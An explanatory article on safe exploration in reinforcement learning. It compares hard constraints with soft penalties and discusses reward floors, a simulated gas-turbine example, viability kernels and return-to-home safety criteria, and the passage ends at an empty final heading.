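# Hard Reward Constraints and Soft Penalties in Safe Reinforcement Learning Exploration

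## What is safe exploration, and what do "hard" and "soft" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to supply the right answers in advance. But this also means the agent usually finds out what an action does by taking it, and some actions do damage the first time.

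Safe exploration is the problem of how an agent can learn without causing damage. Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and the phrase "safe exploration" appears in the title of a 2012 paper by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel. Two later works established the problem in the field. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gathered the scattered research under one name and sorted it into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration as one of five practical accident problems, along with negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift. Its running example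 is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

### The vocabulary, for a robot with a mop

The *state* describes the robot's situation at a given moment, including where it is, how wet the mop is, and which floors are still dirty. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as roll forward or lower the mop. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. Transitions can be partly random, since the same push of the mop sometimes slips. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives either an action or a probability for each action in every state. Learning means changing the policy. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model.

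What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 100 ten steps from now counts as about 35 today. Because transitions and policies can both be random, the usual objective is the *expected* return, the average over possible outcomes.

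García and Fernández call maximising expected return a risk-neutral objective because it ignores how widely returns vary around their average. They illustrate this with an example that Matthias Heger published in 1994. One policy earns 311 + 2γ on average and another earns 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises expected return picks the first. In the worst case, though, the first policy earns 44 + 2γ while the second still earns 310 + 2γ, so the agent risks earning 266 less in exchange for an average gain of 1.

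*Exploration* means taking actions that do not look best on current knowledge, in order to learn what they do. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the action it currently rates highest. Kang, in lecture notes from Seoul National University, explains that the agent's estimates converge to the true values because it samples every action many times. The same property means that the robot will eventually push the mop into the outlet, though a smaller ε delays this. Suppose the robot has five actions available beside the outlet, one of which is to push the mop in, and ε = 0.1. On each visit, a random draw selects that action with probability 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02. The chance that no random draw has selected it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, after 100 visits and about 0.004% after 500.

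More sophisticated exploration may be no safer than random exploration. The R-max algorithm treats untried actions as promising until experience proves otherwise, so it would deliberately send the robot to the outlet. Amodei and colleagues observe that neither R-max nor random exploration tries to avoid danger, and they suspect that strategies which explore coherently over long periods could do more harm than random actions. Dangerous exploration loses some points in an Atari game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Engineers often hard-code a rescue manoeuvre, such as gaining altitude whenever the helicopter flies too low. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but an agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

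A theoretical result also suggests that the conflict goes deeper than flaws in crude methods. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers environments where the agent's own destruction always remains within reach. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in the long run must keep exploring, so in these environments it ends up killed or incapacitated. The paper calls this a "fundamental negative result" for safe exploration and concludes that the field needs to define its goals precisely, since the familiar ones are unsuitable.

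### Safe at the end, or safe along the way

People often confuse two goals in safe exploration. One is a safe final policy, which means the agent behaves safely once learning is over. The other is training-time safety, which means few or no violations while the agent is still learning. A *violation* is one step at which the agent breaks a limit its designers set or enters a state that counts as damage in itself. A robot that wets forty outlets during training and then never wets another has a safe final policy but not training-time safety, which matters if the outlets were real rather than simulated.

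García and Fernández's definition covers both goals, since it asks for safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", but the "and/or" means a method can meet it by being safe in only one of the two. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that an agent may do something catastrophic before its training is complete, even if the objective correctly penalises every unacceptable side effect and a properly trained agent would avoid them all.

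Experiments show that agents can break safety limits during training even when their final policies meet them. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trains agents under a budget for unsafe events. On its Humanoid Velocity task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget during training, but all of them met it at the end. The final scores alone would not have revealed these violations, though the pattern of violations differs from task to task. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported a similar problem with model-free methods, which learn without building a predictive model of their surroundings. They struggled to stay safe during training, however safe their final policy was. The paper's own method, which does build a model, broke the speed limit of a simulated running robot in fewer than 2 of its 100 training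 episodes. It did worse on a car-racing task that allowed no violations, because exploration there was bound to break the rule at the start.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks compare only the return and safety cost of the final policy. Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei had proposed averaging the safety cost over all of training instead. The 2024 paper adds a measure of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, because one long lapse and many brief ones can have the same average safety cost but differ greatly in severity.

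A method can also be safe during training without guaranteeing that the final policy is safe. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of past data and never interacts with the real environment, so its training cannot break anything. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) therefore counts offline algorithms as safe during training, but lists no guarantee about the final policy for several of them.

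### From encouragement to certainty

Designers must decide how strictly an agent has to be safe, as well as when. Suppose the robot's designers give each step a safety cost *c*, which is 1 if the wet mop touches an outlet and 0 otherwise. (Some methods instead define danger using the reward itself, by setting a minimum it must not fall below.) The designers can then require safety at four levels of strictness.

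The weakest approach is encouragement through reward only, where the designers subtract a penalty whenever *c* = 1. Nothing forbids the agent from touching the outlet, and the shortcut past it is still worth taking if the time saved outweighs the penalty.

The next type of constraint has to hold only on average. The designers set a budget *d* and require the expected total cost over an episode, one complete run of the task, to stay within it: E[Σ c] ≤ *d*. This formulation is called a constrained Markov decision process. Extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the budget, but low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

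Satisfaction with high probability means the chance of avoiding a violation must be at least some number *p*, such as 0.999. If *p* applies to each step and the steps are independent, a robot that takes 1,000 steps a night can have a 63% chance of at least one violation per night (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A *joint* chance constraint applies *p* to avoiding any violation during the whole episode, which is much stricter for the same *p*.

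The strongest demand is satisfaction at every step with certainty: *c* must be 0 at each step, whatever happens.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reduce this to three levels that many later authors have adopted. Level III guarantees that the constraint is satisfied at all times. Level II guarantees it with probability *p*, and becomes Level III when *p* is 1. Level I only encourages it, and includes both penalties and expected-cost budgets. Grouping these two makes sense from an engineer's point of view, because neither guarantees anything about a particular run. But it hides the fact that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, whereas a budget limits expected cost regardless of the reward.

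Wachi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, identifying seven formulations. Most of them differ in whether the limit applies to an expected value or must hold with probability 1, and in whether it applies to the total over an episode or to each step. Even a limit on the total that holds with probability 1 lets the robot touch an outlet twice every night if the permitted total is two. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a limit into a step-by-step one by tracking how much of the permitted total remains and requiring that the cost of each step never exceed that amount.

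The order of strengths is also not a strict ranking. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.1 expected violations per night guarantees that the probability of any violation that night is at most 10%. With a budget of one or more, the inequality gives no useful limit on that probability. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) finds that methods built on expected cost have difficulty enforcing a limit on the probability of reaching unsafe states, perhaps partly because they control that probability only indirectly.

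### One policy, five tests

Suppose the robot has finished learning. On 95% of nights the corridor is clear and the robot never goes near the outlet. On the other 5% a trolley blocks the way, so the robot squeezes past the outlet and touches it with the wet mop at steps 40 and 41.

| Test | What the policy scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per night at most 0.1 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | Passes |
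| Expected violations at each step at most 0.05 | 0.05 at steps 40 and 41, otherwise 0 | Passes |
| Chance of any violation in a night at most 10% | 5% | Passes |
| Chance of any violation in a night at most 1% | 5% | Fails |
| No violation at any step, with certainty | Violations on one night in 20 | Fails |

This robot meets its average budget exactly, yet it wets the outlet on about 18 nights a year. The second test covers every step, but the policy still passes because the test averages across nights before comparing the result with the limit. The average also doesn't reflect how concentrated the violations are. A robot that behaved perfectly on 99 nights and held the mop against the outlet for ten steps on the hundredth would have the same expected total of 0.1.

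### What the words "hard" and "soft" commit anyone to

Researchers use "hard" and "soft" inconsistently. Brunke and colleagues reserve "hard" for Level III. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* uses the word for a bound on a probability, and Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies that work under probabilistic constraints. Bouvier, like Krasowski and colleagues, calls budgets on expected cost "soft", although they are stated mathematically as constraints.

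The most useful distinction between hard and soft is whether reward can outweigh a violation. A *soft penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward when something unsafe happens, so enough reward from elsewhere can outweigh it. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that no amount of reward can override. Such a requirement may hold with certainty, with high probability, or only on average, so any use of "hard" should specify which. A cost budget is a hard constraint that holds only on average.

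A paper may pose one safety problem and solve a milder one. In the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, 18 online methods address a budget on expected total cost, and only one of them has a safety guarantee during training. Eight address a fixed limit at every step with probability 1, and seven of those have such a guarantee. This is some reason to prefer the stricter formulation, but not all seven guarantees are equally firm. Krasowski and colleagues list two of the methods, one from 2016 by Matteo Turchetta and colleagues and one from 2018 by Gal Dalal and colleagues, as probabilistic approaches, which may occasionally allow unsafe actions. The classifications differ because Wachi and colleagues sorted methods by the problem each paper set itself, while Krasowski and colleagues sorted them by how firm the resulting assurance is.

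Certainty about safety requires prior knowledge. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system, including errors and disturbances. A checking procedure that uses such a model never approves an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones. Without such a model, they say, provably safe methods do not apply. Even with one, designers often weaken the definition of safety so that harm made unavoidable by other agents does not count against the learner. A guarantee "with certainty" therefore always depends on the model and the definition of violation, and both are worth examining before the guarantee itself. Soft methods need no model because the agent learns about danger from experience, which includes committing safety violations.

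How strict a task's safety constraints should be depends mostly on how much harm one violation would do. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, recommend hard safety where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in autonomous driving or voltage limits in a power system. They recommend soft safety in simulation, or where the agent can recover from a violation, such as briefly going a little too fast. As a compromise, they suggest soft reward shaping during training and, once the agent is in use, a hard filter that stops unsafe actions before the agent executes them. This is sensible for a robot that learns in a simulator, but one that learns in a real office with real outlets needs the filter from its first day of training.

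## How does a reward threshold mark a state as unacceptable?

Before an agent can avoid damage, its designers have to specify what counts as damage. The agent already receives a reward at every step, so one simple approach is to set a minimum and treat any reward below it as damage. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens developed this idea with industrial plants in mind in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They call the minimum τ (tau). It is a *reward floor*, which the reward must not fall below at any step.

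The floor applies to each reward, not to the return. A run with rewards of 3, 3, −5 and 3 has a return of 4, but with a floor of −1 it contains one violation. Applying the floor to each reward also distinguishes this approach from earlier work on risk, such as Heger's worst-case criterion, which changed how an agent weighs uncertain returns. Hans and colleagues point out that when nothing is random, those methods reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the worst return equals the average return. A floor on each reward can still constrain the agent in that case.

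### From one bad reward to a map of danger

A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below the threshold τ. The other definitions work backwards from this one to the states and actions that could lead to a fatal transition. In the table, "may" means with any probability above zero.

| Label | A state has this label if... | An action has this label if... |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (applies to transitions and actions only) | it may cause a fatal transition |
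| Supercritical | no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows | it may lead to a supercritical state |
| Critical | it is not supercritical, but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical | it is neither fatal nor supercritical, but may lead to a critical state |
| Safe | it is neither critical nor supercritical | it is not fatal, supercritical or critical |

The most important category here is the supercritical state, in which no policy can rule out a fatal transition, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and the last reward may have been excellent. It could more plainly be called an *irrecoverable state*. In a critical state, the agent can still avoid a fatal transition if it acts correctly. In a safe state, no single action can cause a fatal transition or make one impossible to rule out, though two bad actions in a row might.

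A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states and, from any critical state, reaches a safe one after a finite number of non-fatal transitions. Safe exploration requires that such a policy exists and that the agent starts in a safe state. The ε-greedy method is not safe because it chooses some actions at random.

These definitions require certainty, so even slight noise in a system can make the labels useless for telling states apart. If every action carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal transition, every state would be supercritical.

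### A gas turbine that hums

Hans and colleagues tested their method on BurnSim, a simulation based on a real problem in turbine control. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high power the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. Two numbers describe the state: the fuel *f*, which stays between 0 and 1, and the humming *h*. At each step the agent can cut the fuel by 0.05, keep it, or raise it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.95. The new fuel level f′ determines the new humming h′ and the reward r:

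h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5) / 5)²

The minimum acceptable reward is τ = −1. The reward rises with fuel, which stands for power, and falls with the square of the amount by which humming exceeds f′/5, the lowest level possible at that fuel. Existing humming grows at every step when fuel is above 0.5, because the factor 2f′ is then greater than 1, and dies down when fuel is below 0.5.

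Suppose the turbine enters the state f = 0.95, h = 5. The reward is 3.61 − 0.93 = 2.68, which is above the floor. The agent cuts the fuel immediately, but the humming still rises to 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 9, and the reward drops to 0.13. After a second cut, the humming is 15.3 and the reward is −6.27, which is fatal.

No other choice escapes. Fuel is already at its maximum, so "increase" has the same effect as "keep", and the agent really has two first moves:

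| First move | Reward | Reward if it then cuts | Reward if it then keeps | Reward if it then increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut fuel to 0.90 | 0.13 | −6.27 | −7.03 | −7.83 |
| Keep fuel at 0.95 | 0.14 | −8.21 | −9.15 | −9.15 |

Every sequence crosses the reward floor on its second step. The reward then falls further, because humming can't stop growing until the fuel is down to 0.5, and the fuel falls by only 0.05 per step. Even if the fuel is cut as fast as possible, humming reaches 88 by then and the reward is about −310.

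The same reasoning shows when it is too late to keep the reward from falling below −1. At a fuel level of 0.5, the reward falls below −1 once humming exceeds about 7.17. A turbine with more fuel than that must pass through 0.5 as the agent cuts fuel, so it is too late if even the fastest cuts would bring it there with humming above 7.17. The next table tracks a turbine whose fuel starts at zero and rises at every step. The fourth column shows the lowest reward still to come if the agent controls the turbine as well as possible from then on.

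| Fuel | Humming | Reward on arrival | Lowest reward to come, at best | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 0.84 | Safe |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | −0.23 | Critical |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | −10.82 | Supercritical |
| 0.95 | 3.35 | 3.21 | −138.45 | Supercritical |

The reward on arrival rises at every step, including the one after which the turbine can't be saved, so an agent that watched only its latest reward would have no warning. At 0.85 the agent can still recover, but it has to cut the fuel seven times in a row to return to a safe state. One more increase gives a reward of 3.14 and makes a fatal transition certain. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2013) use the last row as an example in their patent, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*.

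### Predicting the lowest reward to come

The labels in that table come from equations that an agent in a real plant would not have. Hans and colleagues therefore give the agent a *backup policy*, a controller that can bring the system back to a safe, familiar area, and a *safety function*. The safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive after taking a given action in a given state and then switching to the backup policy. If the estimate is below τ, the agent does not take the action.

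The agent learns the safety function as it explores. Each time it tries a new action and returns under the backup policy, it records the lowest reward along the way. To predict the lowest reward for an untried action, it fits a quadratic surface to nearby records. The patent by Hans and colleagues uses the ten nearest records by default.

If exploration is going well, no recorded reward is below the floor, so the agent must predict fatal outcomes without having seen one. It relies on the trend in the safe records continuing beyond the data. The 2008 paper makes the method conditional on the estimator extrapolating well enough.

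Many plants already have a basic controller that can serve as the backup policy, provided it is safe. BurnSim's controller raises the fuel when it is at or below 0.4 and cuts it otherwise, which keeps the turbine in the range where humming dies down. Where no such controller exists, the agent has to learn a backup policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable because it maximises the sum of rewards, and a policy with the highest sum may pass through a fatal transition.

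The solution is to change the Bellman equation, which defines the value Q of an action through the values of the actions that can follow it. The usual version adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The altered version takes the lower of the two:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is a possible next state, R is the reward for getting there, and a′ is an action available in s′. The innermost term is the lowest future reward from s′ when the agent chooses the action that keeps this reward as high as possible. The equation takes the lower of that value and the immediate reward R, then takes the worst case over possible next states. The result is the lowest reward the agent can expect ever to receive if it always chooses the safest action. The fourth column of the table above gives this value for the best action in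 each state.

The equation needs no discount factor because it takes a minimum of the rewards, rather than a sum that could grow without limit. However, it has a useless solution in which every Q is minus infinity. The patent's method therefore starts every Q at plus infinity, so that the first round of calculation replaces these values with the actual rewards.

### Exploring one level at a time

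With both tools, Hans and colleagues consider the problem "basically solved", but they still have the agent move outward gradually. The starting state is level 0. When the agent reaches a new state by trying an action, that state gets a level one higher than the previous state. A new state reached while following the backup policy keeps the previous state's level, since returning should not increase the danger.

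The agent either tries or rejects as unsafe every action in every state of the current level before it moves up a level. After each step into unknown territory, the backup policy returns it to known territory. The agent then needs a route to the next state with untried actions. In a small deterministic system, it can search a graph of the states and actions it has recorded. In a larger one, it groups similar states into clusters and uses reinforcement learning to find a route, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target cluster and 0 otherwise.

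The paper reports two experiments. One used the existing controller as the backup policy and graph search for navigation. The other learned its backup policy from a teacher's demonstration of 324 transitions and navigated between clusters. Neither ever observed a reward below −1, and both covered large parts of the area that could be explored safely. The researchers then used the collected data to learn policies for running the turbine:

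| Backup policy during exploration | Average reward with dynamic programming | Average reward with neural fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 1.164 | 1.166 |
| Learned from the teacher | 1.132 | 1.166 |

The best possible policy also averages 1.166, so neural fitted Q-iteration, which uses a neural network to estimate action values, matched the optimum in both cases. The data covered the states that the best policy visits, so the floor did not reduce final performance on this problem.

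The quality of the backup policy affected the exploration. According to the patent, the run with the existing controller took about 52,000 steps, while the run with the learned backup policy took about 98,000 and covered a smaller area. The learned policy reduced humming more slowly, so the agent received lower rewards on its way back. The safety function then predicted lower rewards for new actions and rejected them earlier than necessary.

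These results show that the method can work, but they come from a simulation with two state variables and no randomness. The paper lists error estimates for the safety function, high-dimensional systems and clustering in random environments as open questions, and the authors had not yet tried the method on a real plant. The description "basically solved" was therefore generous. Safety is defined as a certainty, but the agent acts on a fitted estimate with no stated bound on its error.

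### Irrecoverable states and the viability kernel

The idea of an irrecoverable state doesn't depend on rewards. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), a study of when penalties produce safe behaviour, starts from a *failure set*, the states that the system should never visit. It then uses the *viability kernel*, a concept from viability theory, which is a branch of mathematics about keeping a system within limits. The kernel is the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. Outside it, the system has either failed already or will fail within a finite time whatever the controller does.

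Their simplest example is a robot driving along a shelf. The failure set contains one point, the ground, where the robot breaks. The viability kernel is the shelf. The air lies between them, where the robot is undamaged but falling. A rule that forbade only broken robots would permit this state. The reward is −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 while falling, so an agent could favor falling for the same reason that the turbine agent favors 0.90.

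A second example, loosely modelled on a satellite, shows why people often can't draw the kernel by inspection. The satellite fails if it crashes into the planet or drifts out of radio range, and both conditions depend only on its distance from the planet. But its thruster is weak, so whether it can still be saved also depends on its velocity. Although the failure set fits in one line, the researchers had to compute the kernel numerically on a grid of 401 by 301 states.

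The turbine fits this description closely, because its reward depends only on the state it enters. States with a reward below −1 form the failure set, and supercritical states are those outside the kernel that have not yet failed. Critical states lie inside the kernel but have at least one action that leaves it. There is even a matching equation. Control engineers often find the kernel with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which computes

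V(x) = max over controllers of ( min over time of the distance to failure )

for a system that starts in state x. (The distance is negative inside the failure set.) This has the same structure as the altered Bellman equation, with distance from failure in place of reward and zero in place of τ.

Massiani and colleagues prove their results only for systems without randomness. With disturbances, the natural replacement is the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. They acknowledge that this set may be empty, in which case they recommend limiting risk instead. The one-in-a-billion chance poses the same difficulty for Hans and colleagues' labels.

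### When the reward is the wrong measurement

A weakness of a reward floor is that a benefit can still offset a harm within a single step, even though good rewards at other steps cannot make up for a bad one. The turbine's reward, for example, combines power, which is desirable, with humming, which is harmful. At a fuel level of 0.5, humming of 7.5 gives a reward of −1.19, which counts as fatal, but at 0.6 the same humming gives −0.74, which does not. If humming is what cracks the combustion chamber, the extra power does not protect it.

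Designers can avoid this by setting the floor on a separate safety measurement. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does this with an unknown "safety feature" that must stay above a threshold wherever the agent goes. A turbine's designers could put a limit on humming alone and use the reward for power. But somebody has to choose the right quantity to measure, and the plant needs a sensor for it.

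Designers can instead label the unacceptable states directly, as Massiani and colleagues do. This suits cases where failure is obvious, such as a crash, but the designers must know the bad states in advance. Labels can also come from data. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* trains a classifier to separate safe regions from unsafe ones when taking measurements on systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines.

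Experts may find it easier to label the safe states instead. In an early version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter, for which experienced pilots can specify ranges of pitch, roll, position and speed within which it would land safely if its controls were shut down. These ranges already take recovery into account, so nobody needs to compute a viability kernel afterwards. The same paper also considers a minimum on *expected* reward, which is a much weaker constraint than a minimum on the reward at every step. For instance, a chemical plant's revenue might have to cover its expenses during exploration.

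### Being able to get back

The main proposal of Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, is that an agent is safe if it can return to where it started. This definition needs neither a reward threshold nor a list of failures. They observe that most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, by which they mean that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. (The term is stricter for Markov chains, which have no actions to choose. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) also requires that the chain does not get trapped in a cycle.) Informally, in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This is not true of the real world, where a helicopter cannot recover from a crash.

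Their criterion imagines that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ:

there is a return policy such that P(the agent reaches home from its state at time T) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. The hard constraint therefore holds only with high probability, and only as far as the agent's beliefs are accurate. Moldovan and Abbeel chose a probability because requiring certainty would be too restrictive. Most environments have a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system.

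The δ-safety criterion can disagree with a reward floor in both directions. In BurnSim, the agent can return from any state by cutting the fuel until both fuel and humming reach zero. From f = 0.95 and h = 5 this takes 19 cuts, with a reward of about −310 on the way, and the simulated turbine ends up back at rest. Every policy is perfectly δ-safe here because the simulation has no state for a broken turbine. In the opposite case, a rover at the bottom of a crater is undamaged and may never receive a bad reward, but it can't get out. A reward floor would not rule this out unless the designers had assigned a low reward to being stuck.

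Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against three definitions that seem simpler than their own. One forbids unsafe states and actions, but risk can depend on how often the agent takes an action. An action with a 1% chance of stranding the agent meets δ = 0.95 if the agent uses it once, but after ten uses the chance of still being able to return is only about 90%, so the action can't be classed as safe or unsafe by itself. This objection applies only when some risk is acceptable. If the permitted risk is zero, even one use is too many, and a map of forbidden states and actions like Hans and colleagues' is enough.

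The agent also needs a single plan that is certain to get it home in every version of the world it considers possible. It isn't enough for each version to contain some route home. Suppose only one of two roads leads home, and the agent doesn't know which. It has no plan that is certain to take the right road, even though a route home certainly exists.

The third definition relies on average transition probabilities. Suppose a door is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked. On average it opens half the time, so an agent that plans with the average expects to get through after a few attempts. But the agent has a 50% chance of never getting through. Moldovan and Abbeel criticize Hans and colleagues, among others, for judging safety from their best estimate of the transitions and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is. The criticism is fair in general but matters little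 in BurnSim, where each action has exactly one outcome.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel replace δ-safety with a stricter requirement that is easier to compute. They use the average transition probabilities but subtract a correction wherever the agent is uncertain about them. They first solve for the best return policy, then for the best exploration policy that respects it. The result is still δ-safe, though the agent may reject some policies that are also safe. In one of their small test grids, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

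The test used a simulated rover exploring a real map of Mars covering 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter places it couldn't leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The middle column shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
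|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safety constraint more than doubled what the rover learned, even at the strictest level shown, but it slowed planning. The rover could not achieve a level of 1.0 on this terrain. A rover that used the uncorrected average probabilities did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with δ set to 0.98, which supports the argument about the door.

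Turchetta and colleagues require both a safety threshold and the ability to return. The agent may visit a new state only if the state meets three conditions. Its safety measurement, estimated from measurements at nearby states, must be above the threshold. The agent must be able to reach it in one step from states already known to be safe. The agent must also be able to return to those states without dropping below the threshold on the way. The third condition rules out the crater, and it would also rule out the turbine's return to rest through a reward of −310. Instead of a backup policy, the agent needs a small set of safe starting states and exact knowledge of where each action leads. It doesn't know the safety measurements in advance, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

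## Why forbid the agent from ever observing a reward below the floor?

Hans and colleagues wanted the turbine agent to collect enough data for a good policy "without ever observing a reward less than −1". This rule is odd for a learning system because bad results are usually as informative as good ones, and an agent with only safe data has to guess where the limit is.

On a real turbine, though, the agent can observe a reward of −6 only after making the combustion chamber hum hard enough to cause damage. In a simulator, the same reward involves no damage, so there is little reason to avoid it. The case for an absolute floor therefore applies only where a low reward comes from real harm. It also requires distinguishing harmful actions from merely poor ones. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car, which may drive slowly while it learns but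 must not hit a pedestrian, even at the start of training.

### Later reward does not repair the damage

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so a hundred good steps can pay for one bad one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply instead. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and the payoff pₜ at step t is the probability of avoiding one at that step, given that none has happened yet:

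P(no catastrophe in T steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

When payoffs are multiplied across steps, a single payoff of 0 makes the whole product 0. Small risks also build up over many steps, so a low average risk isn't enough. The usual goal in online learning is for the average loss per step to shrink towards zero, which still allows any number of serious mistakes. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* extra risk, compared with a human mentor's, to shrink towards zero.

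Some standard definitions of success ignore lasting damage. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy available from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal because no other policy could do better from there.

This part of the argument depends on the harm being irreparable. If a turbine blade costs a week's profit to replace, and breaking one teaches the agent something worth a year's profit, the operator might reasonably accept the loss. Plaut and colleagues count crashing a robotic vehicle as a catastrophe, but a company can buy another vehicle. Whether the crash is irreparable depends on whether it kills or permanently injures someone.

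### An agent can't learn from a penalty it has never received

Even a large penalty cannot replace a floor because, as Saunders and colleagues observe, a model-free agent without prior knowledge avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. At best, the agent commits one violation for each kind of danger.

In one condition of their experiments, a human overseer first blocked every catastrophe, then stopped intervening, leaving the agents with only penalties. In the Atari games Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could get in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents still never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting that catastrophes were bad and had to cause one every so often to relearn it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean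 Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found the same pattern even on toy problems. An agent that has learned to avoid a dangerous state gets no new experience of it, so its neural network can gradually lose what it learned.

An agent can avoid the first violation if it has outside information, such as from a simulator, a human demonstration or a model. A floor also needs such information. Plaut and colleagues note that if an agent can learn only by trying actions, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". Their agent can ask a mentor, and they assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense. *Safe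 Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar rule: the agent acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

The argument matters more in practice because agents can learn something useful while staying above the floor. The turbine agent found the best possible policy without a single violation. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a real quadrotor in flight while keeping it within its safety limits. They started from settings they already knew to be safe, so their result is evidence that an agent can improve on a safe start, but not that it can do without one.

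### Low rewards that do no harm

A low reward can mean poor performance rather than danger. A sluggish quadrotor controller follows its path badly but may be perfectly safe, and if a floor forbids it, the agent loses information about how the controls work. Berkenkamp and colleagues also describe the opposite error. A floor on performance would permit an aggressive controller that scores well because it follows the path closely on average, even though it overshoots and demands more from the motors than their limits allow.

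Like Turchetta and colleagues, they measure safety separately from performance, and they allow several safety limits at once:

maximise f(a) subject to g₁(a) ≥ 0, g₂(a) ≥ 0, …, g_q(a) ≥ 0

Here *a* is a choice of controller settings, f is performance, and each g is a safety measurement, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. Only the g values restrict the agent, so it may now try settings with a low f and learn from them. This answers the objection wherever designers know what to measure. If nobody thought of a failure, no g measures it, though it might have shown up as a drop in performance. Designers who worry about this can add a minimum performance level to the constraints, but that again forbids some harmless settings.

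### Noisy readings

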